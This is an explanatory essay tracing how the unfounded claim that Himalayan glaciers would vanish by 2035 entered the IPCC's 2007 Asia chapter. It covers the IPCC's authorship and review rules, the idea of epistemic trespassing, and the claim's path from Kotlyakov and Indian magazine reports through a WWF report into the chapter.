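# The IPCC's Himalayan glacier error and how claims outside their authors' fields enter assessment reports

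## How an IPCC report is written, and what it means to judge outside one's field

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body whose volunteer scientists assess published climate research for governments. In its Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, it stated that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than glaciers anywhere else in the world and that, at the present rate, the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high. The date had no scientific basis. Himalayan glaciers feed the Indus, the Ganges and the Brahmaputra, and about 500 million people live in the Ganges basin alone, so governments planning their water supply had reason to take the date seriously. It remained in the report after two rounds of review, and the IPCC withdrew it only in January 2010.

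The authors may have known too little about glaciers to judge the claim, or they may have neglected rules that would have exposed the error even without that knowledge. Weighing these explanations requires knowing how the IPCC produces a chapter and what goes wrong when experts judge claims outside their field.

### What the IPCC does

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments (194 by 2010), but scientists write its reports. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in *Climate change assessments* (2010), which defines an assessment as a process in which independent experts review and synthesise the available knowledge that policymakers need for their decisions.

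Some other assessments have included new research. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu 2024) gives the examples of a 1986 report by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, which presented new research, and an American programme on acid rain, which combined new research with a survey of earlier work. The IPCC's founders told it what to assess but not how, and it had its own rules only by March 1991. It settled on surveying existing research and does none itself, so its authors read what other people have measured and decide how far to believe it.

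The IPCC divides its assessments among three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the impacts on nature and people and ways of adapting to them, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting emissions. The InterAcademy Council places meteorology, oceanography and cryospheric science (the study of snow and ice) in Working Group I. It describes Groups II and III as dominated by social sciences such as geography and economics, with a smaller and more diverse set of experts. That description is rough, since Working Group II also has chapters on fresh water and ecosystems, but ice clearly belonged to Working Group I. In the first chapter of Working Group II's 2007 volume, the IPCC (2007) referred readers to Working Group I's chapter on snow and ice, by Lemke and colleagues, for changes in the cryosphere. The 2035 sentence appeared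 in chapter 10 of the Working Group II volume, which covers Asia.

### From outline to final draft

Work on a volume begins with a scoping meeting, at which scientists and government representatives sketch an outline. Governments approve the outline and, together with observer organisations, nominate authors. Each Working Group's Bureau, made up of its elected officers, then chooses the author teams. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *IPCC Principles and Procedures* (2016) reprints the rules as they stood from November 2003, and so during the writing of the 2007 report. A team had to reflect a range of views, expertise and geography, with at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries. The rules did not require the Bureau to check that a team covered every field its chapter touched. The InterAcademy Council found that the IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing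 authors. It also found that the regional chapters of 2007 had few Lead Authors from outside the region, although some of the foremost experts on a region live elsewhere.

The IPCC (2008) describes the roles in an annex to its procedures. Coordinating Lead Authors run a chapter and are responsible for its coherence. Lead Authors produce its sections, though they need not write original text. They must have a proven ability to turn contributions from many experts into scientifically sound text. Contributing Authors supply text, graphs or data on particular points, whether or not a Lead Author has asked for them, and the Lead Authors may edit or merge this material. This is the obvious way for a team to bring in expertise it lacks. Review Editors, normally two per chapter, help find reviewers, make sure that the authors properly consider substantive comments, and check that the text reflects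 real controversies. They do not draft any of the chapter.

The first full draft goes to expert reviewers, normally for eight weeks. The Lead Authors revise it, and the second draft goes to both the experts and governments for at least another eight weeks. After each round, the authors must record how they handled every comment. They then prepare the final draft in consultation with the Review Editors. Reviewers comment "according to their own knowledge and experience", as the IPCC puts it, so a claim is really tested only if someone who knows the subject happens to read that page and comments on it.

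Working Group II's 2007 volume had 20 chapters, 176 Lead Authors, 232 Contributing Authors and 46 Review Editors (IPCC 2009). Its 1,181 expert reviewers and 41 governments submitted more than 40,000 comments, about 230 for every Lead Author.

The Lead Authors decide what the final text says, and the rules make them responsible for it. A Review Editor who thinks the Lead Authors have dismissed a serious objection can advise them and ensure that an annex describes significant differences of scientific opinion, and must report in writing to the Working Group. In the essay *Peer Review*, Edwards, an author on the IPCC's later sixth assessment, compares this process with that of journals. A journal's referee can recommend that the editor reject a paper. An IPCC reviewer can only recommend revisions, including the removal of a statement, and those recommendations go to the people who wrote the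 text.

Edwards also says that the IPCC created the job of Review Editor in 1999, after a public quarrel over late changes to a chapter of its second assessment. How much a Review Editor achieves depends on who holds the job. Of the three on his own 100,000-word chapter, Edwards found one exceptionally diligent and the other two less so, and he thought the task was overwhelming for anyone with a day job. His experience with the sixth assessment is only a rough guide to the fourth, published in 2007, because the sixth drew about 200,000 comments and the fourth some 90,000.

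### The layers of a report

The 2007 report consists of three Working Group volumes and a Synthesis Report. Each volume contains chapters, a Technical Summary and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. The IPCC has three terms for the different ways governments endorse these parts.

| Layer | Who writes it | How governments endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Lead Authors | Acceptance, without line-by-line discussion |
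| Technical Summary | Authors from the chapter teams | Acceptance, together with the chapters |
| Summary for Policymakers | Authors from the chapter teams, under the Working Group's Co-chairs | Approval, line by line |
| Synthesis Report | A team under the IPCC Chair | Adoption, section by section; line-by-line approval of its own summary |

When governments accept a volume, they express the view that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they do not endorse each sentence. Under the procedures that EPA reprints, the cover of each volume must carry a warning that the Working Group has accepted the report "but not approved in detail".

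The 2035 date appeared in the chapter but not in the Technical Summary, the Summary for Policymakers or the Synthesis Report, as Skeptical Science's explanatory article *Himalayan glaciers* notes. The Synthesis Report contains a broader projection that losses of glaciers and snow will accelerate through the century and reduce the water available in regions that depend on meltwater from major mountain ranges, where more than one-sixth of the world's people live. The IPCC (2010) quoted and defended that projection in its statement of January 2010. The projection did not depend on the date, which occupied part of one paragraph in a volume of 938 pages. The date's obscure position limited the damage to the IPCC's main conclusions, and it also meant that no government delegation ever had to agree to the sentence in a plenary session.

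### Sources from outside the journals

Most of the work that IPCC authors cite has already passed peer review at a scientific journal, and they normally rely on that check. The exception is grey literature, meaning sources published outside peer-reviewed journals, such as reports by agencies, companies and campaign groups.

The size of the exception depends on the Working Group. Bjurström and Polk, whose figures the InterAcademy Council cites, analysed the 14,000 references in the IPCC's previous report, of 2001. Articles in peer-reviewed journals made up 84 per cent of the references in Working Group I, 59 per cent in Working Group II and 36 per cent in Working Group III. These shares do not measure whether the sources were right, and the Council saw good reasons for the differences. Much of what is known about adaptation on farms, for instance, is in reports by farmers' cooperatives, government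 agencies and the World Bank, and leaving them out would make an assessment poorer. About four in ten references in Working Group II came from outside peer-reviewed journals, so a campaign group's report would not have looked out of place there.

The IPCC allowed such sources under conditions it set in 1999, which still applied in 2007. Authors who wanted to use one had to assess it critically, and the chapter team had to review its "quality and validity" before using any result from it. Authors also had to send the Working Group's Co-chairs a copy, with the names of one or two people who could provide more information. The Co-chairs had to index these copies and send them to any reviewer who asked. Review Editors had to ensure that authors selected and used such material consistently. The reference list had to mark each of these sources as unpublished.

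These rules are loosely worded. Every source without peer review had to be labelled as not published, even a campaign group's printed report. The requirement to send the Co-chairs a copy mentions only "unpublished" sources, so an author in a hurry could have thought such a report exempt. The InterAcademy Council read the rules more broadly, as requiring authors to supply a copy of every source without peer review and to label it as not peer-reviewed. It judged the procedure adequate but found few sources with any such label in the 2007 volumes. Under either reading, authors still had to judge a source's quality. That is the hardest of these duties for an outsider, because a person has to know something about glaciers to tell whether a predicted date for a glacier's disappearance is plausible.

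### Epistemic trespassing

Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) defines trespassers as thinkers who have the competence to judge well in one field but pass judgment in another, where they lack it. His leading example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who asserted that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and accused the medical establishment of fraud when its studies showed otherwise.

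Here, a field is a set of questions, and it can be much narrower than a university discipline. An expert in a field is someone who has, at a given time, enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Expertise does not depend on holding a title or post, or on being right. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, though he held many mistaken views. A false statement in a report therefore does not prove that its authors trespassed, which means making an out-of-field claim, one they lack the expertise to judge. An out-of-field claim may also be true by luck.

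Ballantyne distinguishes three ways experts can fall short when they judge outside their field. They may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. A hydrologist, for example, might be able to follow a survey of glacier lengths but never have read one. An economist might have every survey but be unable to tell a sound estimate of ice loss from a careless one. Reading the surveys would help the hydrologist, but the economist would need a glaciologist's help to judge them.

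On this account, people who realise that they are in one of these positions have reason to lower their confidence unless they have a good defence. Ballantyne considers three defences: the other field might have nothing relevant to offer, the trespasser's own evidence might settle the matter outright, or the trespasser's skills might carry over. He thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of them. On the third, which is the most tempting, he cites experiments on the transfer of learning. In one, first performed in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water. Those who had heard an explanation of refraction adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, so skills do carry over between very similar tasks. They often fail to carry over when the subject matter changes. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle in a medical setting failed to solve the same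 puzzle in a military one. Trespassers also tend not to notice the failure, because they lack the knowledge they would need to spot a bad judgment.

Ballantyne objects to confident opinions about another field, but he does not object to investigating it, and he leaves several honest ways to proceed. One is to acquire the missing expertise. Another is to answer only the part of a question that lies within one's own field, if the question can be divided that way, or to make the claim conditional on what the other field shows. A third is to work with people who have the expertise. He compares this to an easement, the legal right to cross someone else's land, and writes that "Perhaps this means we should never trespass alone".

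In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers, people who judge outside their own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they hold that a justified trespasser must also have a refined sense of how to defer and to whom. This requirement closely fits the situation of IPCC authors, who defer to somebody on nearly everything in an assessment. Much depends on whether they defer to glaciologists writing in a journal or to a campaign group's writers.

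### A question that needs several fields

Almost everyone who tries to answer certain questions has to trespass outside their own field. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when a reliable answer takes evidence or skills, or both, from two or more fields. He cites the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study.

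"When will these glaciers go, and who will lack water?" is a question of the same kind. Glaciologists study how much ice there is and how fast it is shrinking, and climatologists study how much the region will warm. Hydrologists can estimate what share of a river's flow comes from ice and what share from rain. Agronomists, demographers and economists would have to work out who depends on that flow, for what, and what they could do instead. In the glacier section of the Asia chapter, the IPCC (2007) covered most of these subjects in a single paragraph. It gave the area of the ice, the 12,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water stored there, the rivers, and the 500 million people of the Ganges basin. The 2035 sentence opened the next paragraph.

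A chapter on impacts had to discuss the glaciers, because their water mattered to the people it covered, but it did not have to give its own date for the glaciers' disappearance. The two subjects can be separated fairly well, and the IPCC already assigned the ice to Working Group I and the effects on people to Working Group II. A conditional sentence would have kept the chapter within its field: if the glaciers shrink as Working Group I's literature projects, these rivers will change in such a way and these people will be affected. The IPCC's procedures also allowed the chapter to draw on help from Contributing Authors and from Working Group I reviewers.

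Instead, they printed the claim without qualifying the science and expressed great confidence in it. In the IPCC's guidance for the 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90 per cent, and "very high confidence" meant at least nine chances in ten of being correct. A "very high" likelihood is on neither scale, but few readers would have taken it to mean much less.

Writing outside one's field does not explain every error on that page. The section begins by stating that Himalayan glaciers cover about three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres. The next paragraph gives a total area of 500,000 square kilometres, which would shrink to 100,000 by 2035. Anyone who converts the hectares to square kilometres can see, without knowing any glaciology, that the two total areas cannot both describe the same glaciers.

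## Where the date 2035 came from, 1996 to 2005

The IPCC's paragraph gives 2035 both as the year by which the glaciers would disappear and as the year by which their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, leaving a fifth of it. The disappearance date comes from remarks that journalists attributed to an Indian glaciologist in 1999. The area figures come from a worldwide estimate by a Russian glaciologist, who gave the year as 2350.

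Either claim would have surprised the IPCC's glaciologists a few years earlier. According to The Independent's *Meltdown in the mountains* (2000), they had written in the mid-1990s that the region's glaciers "should continue to exist into the 22nd century", even if warming was severe.

### Kotlyakov's estimate for 2350

In 1996 UNESCO published *Variations of snow and ice in the past and at present*, a report by the International Commission for Snow and Ice, a body of glaciologists. In it, several authors summarised research from 1987 to 1991. One was Vladimir Kotlyakov of the Russian Academy of Sciences, a former president of the commission. He expected the "extrapolar glaciation of the Earth" to decay at "rapid, catastrophic rates", its area falling from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In an analysis for Yale Climate Connections, Banerjee and Collins (2010) conclude that his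 text dates from 1991.

Extrapolar glaciation means all the glaciers outside the polar regions. *Satellite-era glacier changes in High Asia* (Kargel, Armstrong and colleagues, 2009), a set of slides for a NASA press conference, describes the figure as a rough estimate that leaves out glaciers in basins of internal drainage, where the rivers never reach the sea. The Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres. Kotlyakov was writing about an area 15 times as large, and the area he expected to remain in 2350 would still be three times that of the Himalayan glaciers today.

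### Down To Earth, April 1999

*Glaciers beating retreat*, published by the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth on 30 April 1999, contains both uses of 2035. Mridula Chettri, the journalist who wrote it, attributed the disappearance date to the International Commission for Snow and Ice and its "recent study on Asian glaciers". She quoted the commission as saying that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and that, at the present rate, "the likelihood of them disappearing by the year 2035 is very high". She also quoted Syed Iqbal Hasnain, a glaciologist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi who chaired the commission's Working Group on Himalayan Glaciology. He said the glaciers might disappear "much sooner" if the Earth went on warming at the current rate.

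Hasnain was the only credited author of the commission's study, as Banerjee and Collins point out, though Chettri's readers would have thought that an international body and a professor had reached the same view. Nothing in the study resembles the sentence Chettri quoted. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues found that Hasnain gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance and did not compare their retreat with that of glaciers elsewhere.

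Hasnain's group had apparently not submitted its final report when Down To Earth cited it. A companion article in the magazine, *Melting into thin air*, said the report would be submitted in July 1999, more than two months after the issue came out. The report survives as an appendix to the unpublished minutes of the commission's July meeting. Banerjee and Collins suggest that Chettri attributed to the report something she thought Hasnain had told her in an interview. This is an inference, and an earlier draft of the report might have contained the date, though nobody has produced one.

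Chettri named Kotlyakov and the UNESCO document as the source of the area figures but changed Kotlyakov's sentence in two important ways. Chettri's version called the Earth's extrapolar glaciation "the glacier", which readers of an article about the Himalayas would take to mean Himalayan ice, and it changed the date from 2350 to 2035. Kotlyakov's figures imply a loss of about 1,100 square kilometres a year, but the new date raises that to about 11,000.

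Kargel and colleagues call the second 2035 an "apparent typographic error", and it does have the same four digits as 2350. It is less clear why the slip produced exactly the year Chettri had just given for the glaciers' disappearance. A writer with 2035 already in her notes could easily have misread 2350. Equally, the disappearance date might have originated when somebody misread Kotlyakov. No document supports either explanation.

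Chettri's article also included a table, "Receding rivers of ice", which listed the retreat of eight Himalayan glaciers and gave no source. The table did not come from Hasnain's report. Banerjee and Collins found that the two gave the same dates and distances for only one glacier, the Ponting. Hasnain gave a retreat of 3,000 metres for the Pindari glacier, and Chettri gave 2,840 metres over the same period.

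### What Hasnain told New Scientist

Fred Pearce, a British environmental journalist, covered the story in *New Scientist* on 5 June 1999. The blog post *After climategate glaciergate* (2010) reproduces the article's key sentences. Pearce reported that a new study, due to go before the commission in July, predicted that most of the region's glaciers "will vanish within 40 years as a result of global warming". That wording was Pearce's own. He directly quoted Hasnain as saying that all the glaciers in the middle Himalayas were retreating. In a later article, which Skeptical Science quotes, Pearce wrote that Hasnain had told him all the glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas could disappear by 2035. This claim was narrower than Chettri's, which covered the whole range.

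Pearce had not seen the study when he wrote about it. He told Leake and Hastings (2010, *UN Climate Chief Admits Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers Warning*) that he noticed Hasnain's claims in an Indian magazine and rang him, and that Hasnain said he was bringing a report "containing those numbers" to Britain. Pearce later obtained a copy and found no mention of 2035. Elsewhere he described the exchange as an email interview. Banerjee and Collins noted the discrepancy and said the email could resolve it, if it still exists.

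Hasnain's own statements of January 2010 are hard to reconcile. When Pearce interviewed him again, he called his 1999 comment "speculative", which implies that he had made it. By 25 January he was denying that he had ever given the date. He told Acharya (2010), in *Indian Glaciologist Fires Back at Climate Sceptics*, that it was a "journalistic assumption interpolated by the interviewer". He also said that he had seen the mistake ten years earlier and had not asked for a correction because it was not in a scientific journal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?*

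Pearce cannot have invented the date, since Chettri had printed it five weeks before him. Hasnain's denial could still be true if Chettri misheard him and Pearce took the year from her article, but Pearce recalls that Hasnain confirmed the numbers. Dialogue Earth's *Himalayan glaciers "gone by 2035"* summarises a newspaper report in which Hasnain, by then at another institute, again gives 2035 for the central and eastern Himalayas. The quotation opens with the same sentence that Pearce had printed in 1999, so the newspaper may have reused old material, which weakens the report as evidence against Hasnain. Hasnain's written report had no date in it, and by his own account he let the error stand for a decade.

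Meanwhile, other outlets repeated the claim. In March 2000 The Independent printed the sentence about the glaciers disappearing, almost in Chettri's words, as the conclusion of Hasnain's four-year study. The trade news site edie credited it to the commission in *Himalayan glaciers are the melting faster than ever*. In a later article, *Melting into oblivion*, Down To Earth again attributed the "receding faster" claim to the commission and referred readers to its own 1999 story. By then a search for 2035 would have turned up several reports that seemed separate but all relied on the same few remarks.

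### The WWF report of 2005

In March 2005 the Nepal office of the conservation organisation WWF published the report that the IPCC would cite, *An Overview of Glaciers, Glacier Retreat, and Subsequent Impacts*. Thomas and Rai (2005) compiled it from three country studies. The contributors had relevant knowledge. One worked in the snow and glacier unit of Nepal's hydrology department, one at a cold-regions institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one in a glacier research group at Hasnain's university. But the report was a campaigning document that went through no formal scientific review.

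The WWF report mentions the early disappearance of the glaciers in two places. In the overview, Thomas and Rai cite *New Scientist* and attribute the phrase about glaciers vanishing within 40 years to Hasnain, although it was Pearce's summary. The 2035 date comes later, in a passage that Skeptical Science reproduces, which says the "livelihood" (a misprint for "likelihood") of the glaciers disappearing by 2035 is very high. Apart from the misprint, this is the wording Chettri had attributed to the commission. The WWF report also credits the commission, as Connor (2010) notes in *A distraction of Himalayan proportions*.

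The WWF report does not include Kotlyakov's figures, and its own figures contradict them. The foreword gives the area of the Himalayan glaciers as 33,000 square kilometres, and the chapter on India gives 33,200. On the same page as the 40-year claim, Thomas and Rai mention forecasts that up to a quarter of the world's mountain glacier mass could disappear by 2050 and up to half by 2100. They do not explain why the Himalayas would lose most of their glaciers so much sooner.

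| Source | Date | Status | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlyakov | 1996 | UNESCO technical document | Glaciers outside the polar regions shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2350 | Origin of the area figures |
| Down To Earth | April 1999 | Magazine article | Himalayan glaciers very likely to disappear by 2035; "the glacier" shrinks from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2035 | First known disappearance date; 2350 becomes 2035; the world's glaciers become "the glacier" |
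| Pearce, *New Scientist* | June 1999 | Magazine news item | Most of the region's glaciers vanish within 40 years; those in the central and eastern Himalayas by 2035 | Smaller region; Kotlyakov's figures drop out |
| Hasnain's report | July 1999 | Unpublished | Himalayan glaciers are retreating; no date | Others credit it with a date it does not contain |
| Thomas and Rai, for WWF | March 2005 | Campaign report without formal review | Glaciers vanish within 40 years; very likely to disappear by 2035 | Pearce's summary becomes a quotation from Hasnain |

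### Two accounts of how the text reached the IPCC

Cogley and colleagues gave the first detailed account of the error's origins in January 2010. They traced the disappearance sentence to the WWF report, which had cited a *New Scientist* article about an unpublished study. They traced the area figures to Kotlyakov through a literature search, and concluded that the IPCC's sentence containing those figures was an inaccurate copy of his.

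The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) gave the same account that July in *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), without mentioning Down To Earth. This is weak confirmation, because PBL drew on the slides by Kargel and colleagues, who included Cogley and who themselves called the link to Kotlyakov circumstantial. PBL also found that the misdated area figures appear in the Technical Summary of Working Group II's volume, where the glaciers shrink to 100,000 square kilometres "by the 2030s".

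Some testimony from Murari Lal, who oversaw the Asia chapter, supports Cogley and colleagues. He told Leake and Hastings that the comments in the WWF report came from a respected Indian scientist and that it had been reasonable to trust him. This suggests that the WWF report was the chapter's source for the disappearance date, but it cannot explain the area figures. To take those directly from Kotlyakov's text, an IPCC author would have had to find it, misread both its date and its subject, and leave it out of the references. Chettri had already changed both the date and the subject in 1999.

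Banerjee and Collins therefore argue that both sentences, and the table beside them, came from Down To Earth. The IPCC's sentence about area differs from Chettri's only in adding the word "likely" and abbreviating a unit. Copying would also explain why that sentence begins with "Its" even though the IPCC's previous sentence is about "glaciers". In Chettri's article, the preceding words were "The glacier".

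The sentence about the glaciers disappearing is less decisive evidence, since much of its wording is also in the WWF report. But the IPCC's version contains two conditions that mean nearly the same thing, "if the present rate continues" and, later, "if the Earth keeps warming at the current rate". One appears in Chettri's quotation from the commission and the other in her quotation from Hasnain, along with the idea that the glaciers might disappear sooner. The IPCC's sentence reads as if it combined the two quotations.

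The IPCC's table matches Chettri's even more closely. It has the same eight glacier records, with the same dates and distances in the same arbitrary order, plus a second record for the Gangotri glacier. The WWF table gives only yearly averages, and most of its records cover different periods or other glaciers.

One row contains an arithmetic error. The end of the Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, or about 23 metres a year over 121 years. Chettri's table and the IPCC's both gave 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21. The WWF report has the correct figure. Connor, who credits the meteorologist John Nielsen-Gammon with spotting the mistake, blamed whoever did the calculation within the IPCC, but the error had been in print since 1999. The IPCC has since corrected the rate to 23.5 metres a year. The other eight rows of the IPCC's table are right, so two people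 are very unlikely to have made this one mistake independently.

Banerjee and Collins considered whether WWF had quietly corrected its report after the scandal broke. The copy they checked, from 19 January 2010, still had its original creation date of March 2005 and gave 23 metres. Another possibility is that Chettri and the IPCC's authors both copied an older table that nobody has identified. This would explain the Pindari row, but that older source would also have to contain the altered Kotlyakov sentence.

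Other parts of the IPCC's section also appear to come from the same issue of Down To Earth. The IPCC wrote that the glaciers supply the "innumerable rivers that flow across the Indo-Gangetic plains", a phrase from the issue's introduction. The companion article, *Melting into thin air*, gives the same figure as the IPCC for the Gangotri glacier's retreat between 1842 and 1935, 7.3 metres a year. It also quotes the Indian glacier specialist Jagdish Bahadur as saying that "Himalayan glacial snowfields" store about 12,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water, a statement the IPCC repeated almost word for word.

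Much like Kotlyakov's figures, the water figure had lost its original scope. Bahadur's *Himalayan glaciers* (1998) applied it to a far larger area, which included seasonal snow and about 100,000 square kilometres of glaciers, counting those in Tibet. Kargel and colleagues estimate that the Himalayan glaciers alone hold about 3,400 cubic kilometres of water.

But the section also shares wording with the WWF report. Thomas and Rai wrote that the glaciers "form a unique reservoir that supports mighty perennial rivers", named the Indus, Ganga and Brahmaputra, and called them the lifelines of millions of people. The IPCC's paragraph has nearly the same sentence, and the same estimate that glaciers cover 17 per cent of the mountain area. The chapter's authors may have taken these from the WWF report or from an older text that both used. If they used the WWF report, they did more than add it late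 to the reference list, and Cogley and colleagues were partly right about the sources. The area figures and the table still suggest that the chapter's authors used Down To Earth.

The WWF citation beside text from a magazine was absent from the earlier drafts and appeared in the final one, after a reviewer had complained that the section had only one reference. Banerjee and Collins fill in the undocumented part with a scenario they call speculation. In it, one author pastes in the magazine's text, perhaps as working notes, and the source gets lost. A different author, needing a reference, then finds the WWF report, sees that it covers the same subject and cites it. Banerjee and Collins quote nobody from the chapter team in support.

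Under either account, anyone who had looked up the citation, even without knowing any glaciology, would have found that the WWF report contained the disappearance date but not the area figures, and that its foreword gave the glaciers' area as 33,000 square kilometres. Tracing the date to its origin would have been much harder. Kotlyakov's text had been in print since 1996, but Hasnain's report was unpublished and became available online only in November 2009, when the glaciologist Georg Kaser apparently scanned it at Cogley's request. Until then, an author who wanted to know whether Hasnain had predicted 2035 would have had to ask him or the commission for a copy.

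## The Asia chapter under review, 2004 to 2007

By the autumn of 2005, the first full draft of the Asia chapter contained both uses of 2035 and cited no source for either. Expert reviewers read that draft, and experts and governments read a second one in the summer of 2006. Some found faults in the glacier section. The chapter's authors replied to their comments and often promised a change, but most of the faults remained when the IPCC published the volume in April 2007.

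### The authors and their fields

*Asia* (Cruz, Harasawa and colleagues, 2007) lists ten main authors on its title page. The four Coordinating Lead Authors were Rex Victor Cruz of the Philippines, Hideo Harasawa of Japan, Murari Lal of India and Shaohong Wu of China. The six Lead Authors came from Russia, Mongolia, Japan, Iran, China and Vietnam. The chapter also had 13 Contributing Authors and two Review Editors, Daniel Murdiyarso of Indonesia and Shuzo Nishioka of Japan.

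The title page gives each person's country but not their field. The authors' own publications, as cited by the chapter and its reviewers, partly show what they worked on. Lal had written on heatwaves, drought, and cyclones in the Bay of Bengal and the Arabian Sea. Yurij Anokhin of Russia had written on the fresh water in Lake Baikal, Batima Punsalmaa of Mongolia on drought, and Congxian Li of China on Pacific cyclones. Nguyen Huu Ninh of Vietnam had co-edited a book on social vulnerability to environmental change there. Harasawa had published with Nishioka, who then served as a Review Editor of Harasawa's chapter.

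None of the ten was a glaciologist, and the glacier section cites none of their work. Ten people could not have included a specialist in everything the chapter covered, from rice yields and cholera to coral reefs and city growth, so the lack of a glaciologist was not in itself a failing. The obvious remedy was to recruit a Contributing Author who knew about glaciers. The team did recruit more Contributing Authors during the review, but for a different reason.

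The IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006) opens with comments from Working Group II's Co-chairs and their Technical Support Unit, the office that managed the drafting. They thought eight Contributing Authors were too few for such a large continent. They also counted six authors of all ranks from China, five from Japan, one from India and none from Indonesia, and said it would "look better" if absent countries contributed. This second comment considered only nationality and did not ask which subjects the team lacked. The second draft, *Asia* (Harasawa, Lal and colleagues, 2006), still had no Contributing Author from India. The printed chapter has five new Contributing Authors, three of them Indian.

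From the earliest draft onwards, they told the authors that the chapter contained too much climate science and that some of it belonged in Working Group I's volume. They were mainly concerned about length, as the second draft was still about 25 per cent too long, and they did not apply this criticism to the glaciers.

The IPCC had glaciologists working on another chapter. *Observations*, the draft of Working Group I's chapter on snow and ice (Lemke, Ren and colleagues), lists Georg Kaser of Austria as a Lead Author and Graham Cogley of Canada as a Contributing Author. Both later helped to trace the error. In January 2010 Kaser told a news agency that the Asia team might have been good hydrologists or botanists but were "without any knowledge in glaciology" (Hood, 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*).

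Kaser was not a neutral witness, because he also said the IPCC had ignored his warning about the date. His "might have been" suggests he was guessing at the authors' fields, and Lal, for one, had published on climate. But the authors' publications support his main point. His other remark, that there was "a kind of amateurism" among the experts from the region, is less fair as an explanation, because Asia had glacier specialists, and three of them had contributed to the WWF report that the chapter cites.

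### What was wrong with the passage

The printed section, the IPCC's *The Himalayan glaciers* (2007), gave two incompatible outcomes for 2035 and gave the greater loss the higher likelihood. It described the likelihood of the glaciers disappearing as "very high" but said only that their area would "likely" shrink by four-fifths. Glaciers must lose four-fifths of their area before they vanish, so total loss cannot be more probable than a four-fifths loss.

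The starting area of 500,000 square kilometres contradicts the section's opening figure and is far too large under any definition of the range. Bolch (2012) estimated about 40,800 square kilometres for the Himalaya and the Karakoram together, and the highest published estimate he lists is 49,650.

The chapter cited a table to support its claim that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than those "in any other part of the world". All nine rows are about Himalayan glaciers, so the table cannot support a comparison with anywhere else. Two of the records end in 1957 and 1966, which makes them poor evidence of what was happening in 2007. One row also contained the Pindari division error. The comparison was wrong, or at least far too sweeping. The US National Research Council's *Himalayan Glaciers* (2012) concluded that glaciers in the east and centre of the region were retreating at rates comparable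 to those elsewhere, while some in the west were stable and perhaps advancing.

The phrase "likelihood is very high" is not one of the IPCC's defined terms. In their analysis for Yale Climate Connections, Banerjee and Collins found that experienced journalists confused it with the official "very likely". The New York Times misquoted the chapter as saying "very likely", and the Sunday Times quoted it correctly but told readers that the phrase meant more than 90 per cent.

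The required speed of melting is the hardest flaw to excuse. Cogley and colleagues calculated in their letter to *Science* that the glaciers would have to lose ice about 25 times as fast between 1999 and 2035 as they had between 1960 and 1999. Kaser told Hood that the rate of ice loss would have to rise twentyfold, which would take a warming of at least 12 degrees Celsius. The date can also be tested without these specialists' estimates, because the chapter made it conditional on the present rate continuing and printed retreat rates just below it. The chapter gave the Gangotri glacier a length of 30.2 kilometres and a recent retreat of 23 metres a year. At that rate it would lose about 650 metres by 2035, or 2 per cent of its length, and would take some 1,300 years to disappear. A glacier also thins as it retreats, so this is not a forecast of how long the Gangotri will last, but it does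 show how far the date was from the chapter's own figures.

A less noticed error concerns population. The authors wrote that the 500 million people of the Ganges basin were about 10 per cent of the population "in the region". When a reviewer asked which region they meant, they replied South Asia. Cruz and colleagues give national populations in a table near the start of the chapter. The five South Asian countries named in the glacier section had about 1.4 billion people between them, so the correct share is about 35 per cent. The first draft had 10 per cent of "the total human population", which was only a little too high, but somebody added the words "in the region" during revision.

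### The first draft, autumn 2005

Reviewers had until 4 November 2005 to comment on the first draft, the IPCC's *Asia* (2005). Its glacier section has nearly the same two sentences as the printed version, with another between them: "The glaciers will be decaying at rapid, catastrophic rates." Those are Kotlyakov's words as Down To Earth had printed them, with "the glacier" changed to the plural but "Its" left at the start of the next sentence. The extra sentence is further evidence that the text came from the magazine and not from the WWF report.

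The first draft also includes a passage on the Dokriani Bamak glacier that the authors cut before publication. The glacier was five kilometres long and had been retreating by an average of 16.5 metres a year. The authors called its 20-metre retreat in 1998 "a phenomenal melt rate", but even at that rate it would have taken 250 years to disappear.

The IPCC's *Expert Review of First Order Draft* (2005) contains six comments from five reviewers specifically about this section. None of them questioned the 2035 date.

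Shavkat Azimov of the Tajik Academy of Sciences shared the authors' concern and offered figures from Tajikistan, where the Zerafshan glacier had retreated by almost a kilometre between 1908 and 1986. That is about 13 metres a year, close to the rate for the Milam glacier in the chapter's Himalayan table. Azimov meant his figures as support, but they were also slight evidence against the claim that Himalayan glaciers were retreating fastest. The authors said they had moved the information to another section.

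Thinley Namgyel, of the National Environment Commission, recommended studies of glaciers in Nepal and Bhutan and gave a web address for a report by two international bodies. The authors replied "Yes – revised", but the printed section does not cite the report. Uriel Safriel, an Israeli reviewer, could not tell how much of the section repeated earlier ones or how much concerned the last five years. The authors answered that they had avoided repetition and provided the available statistics on recent trends.

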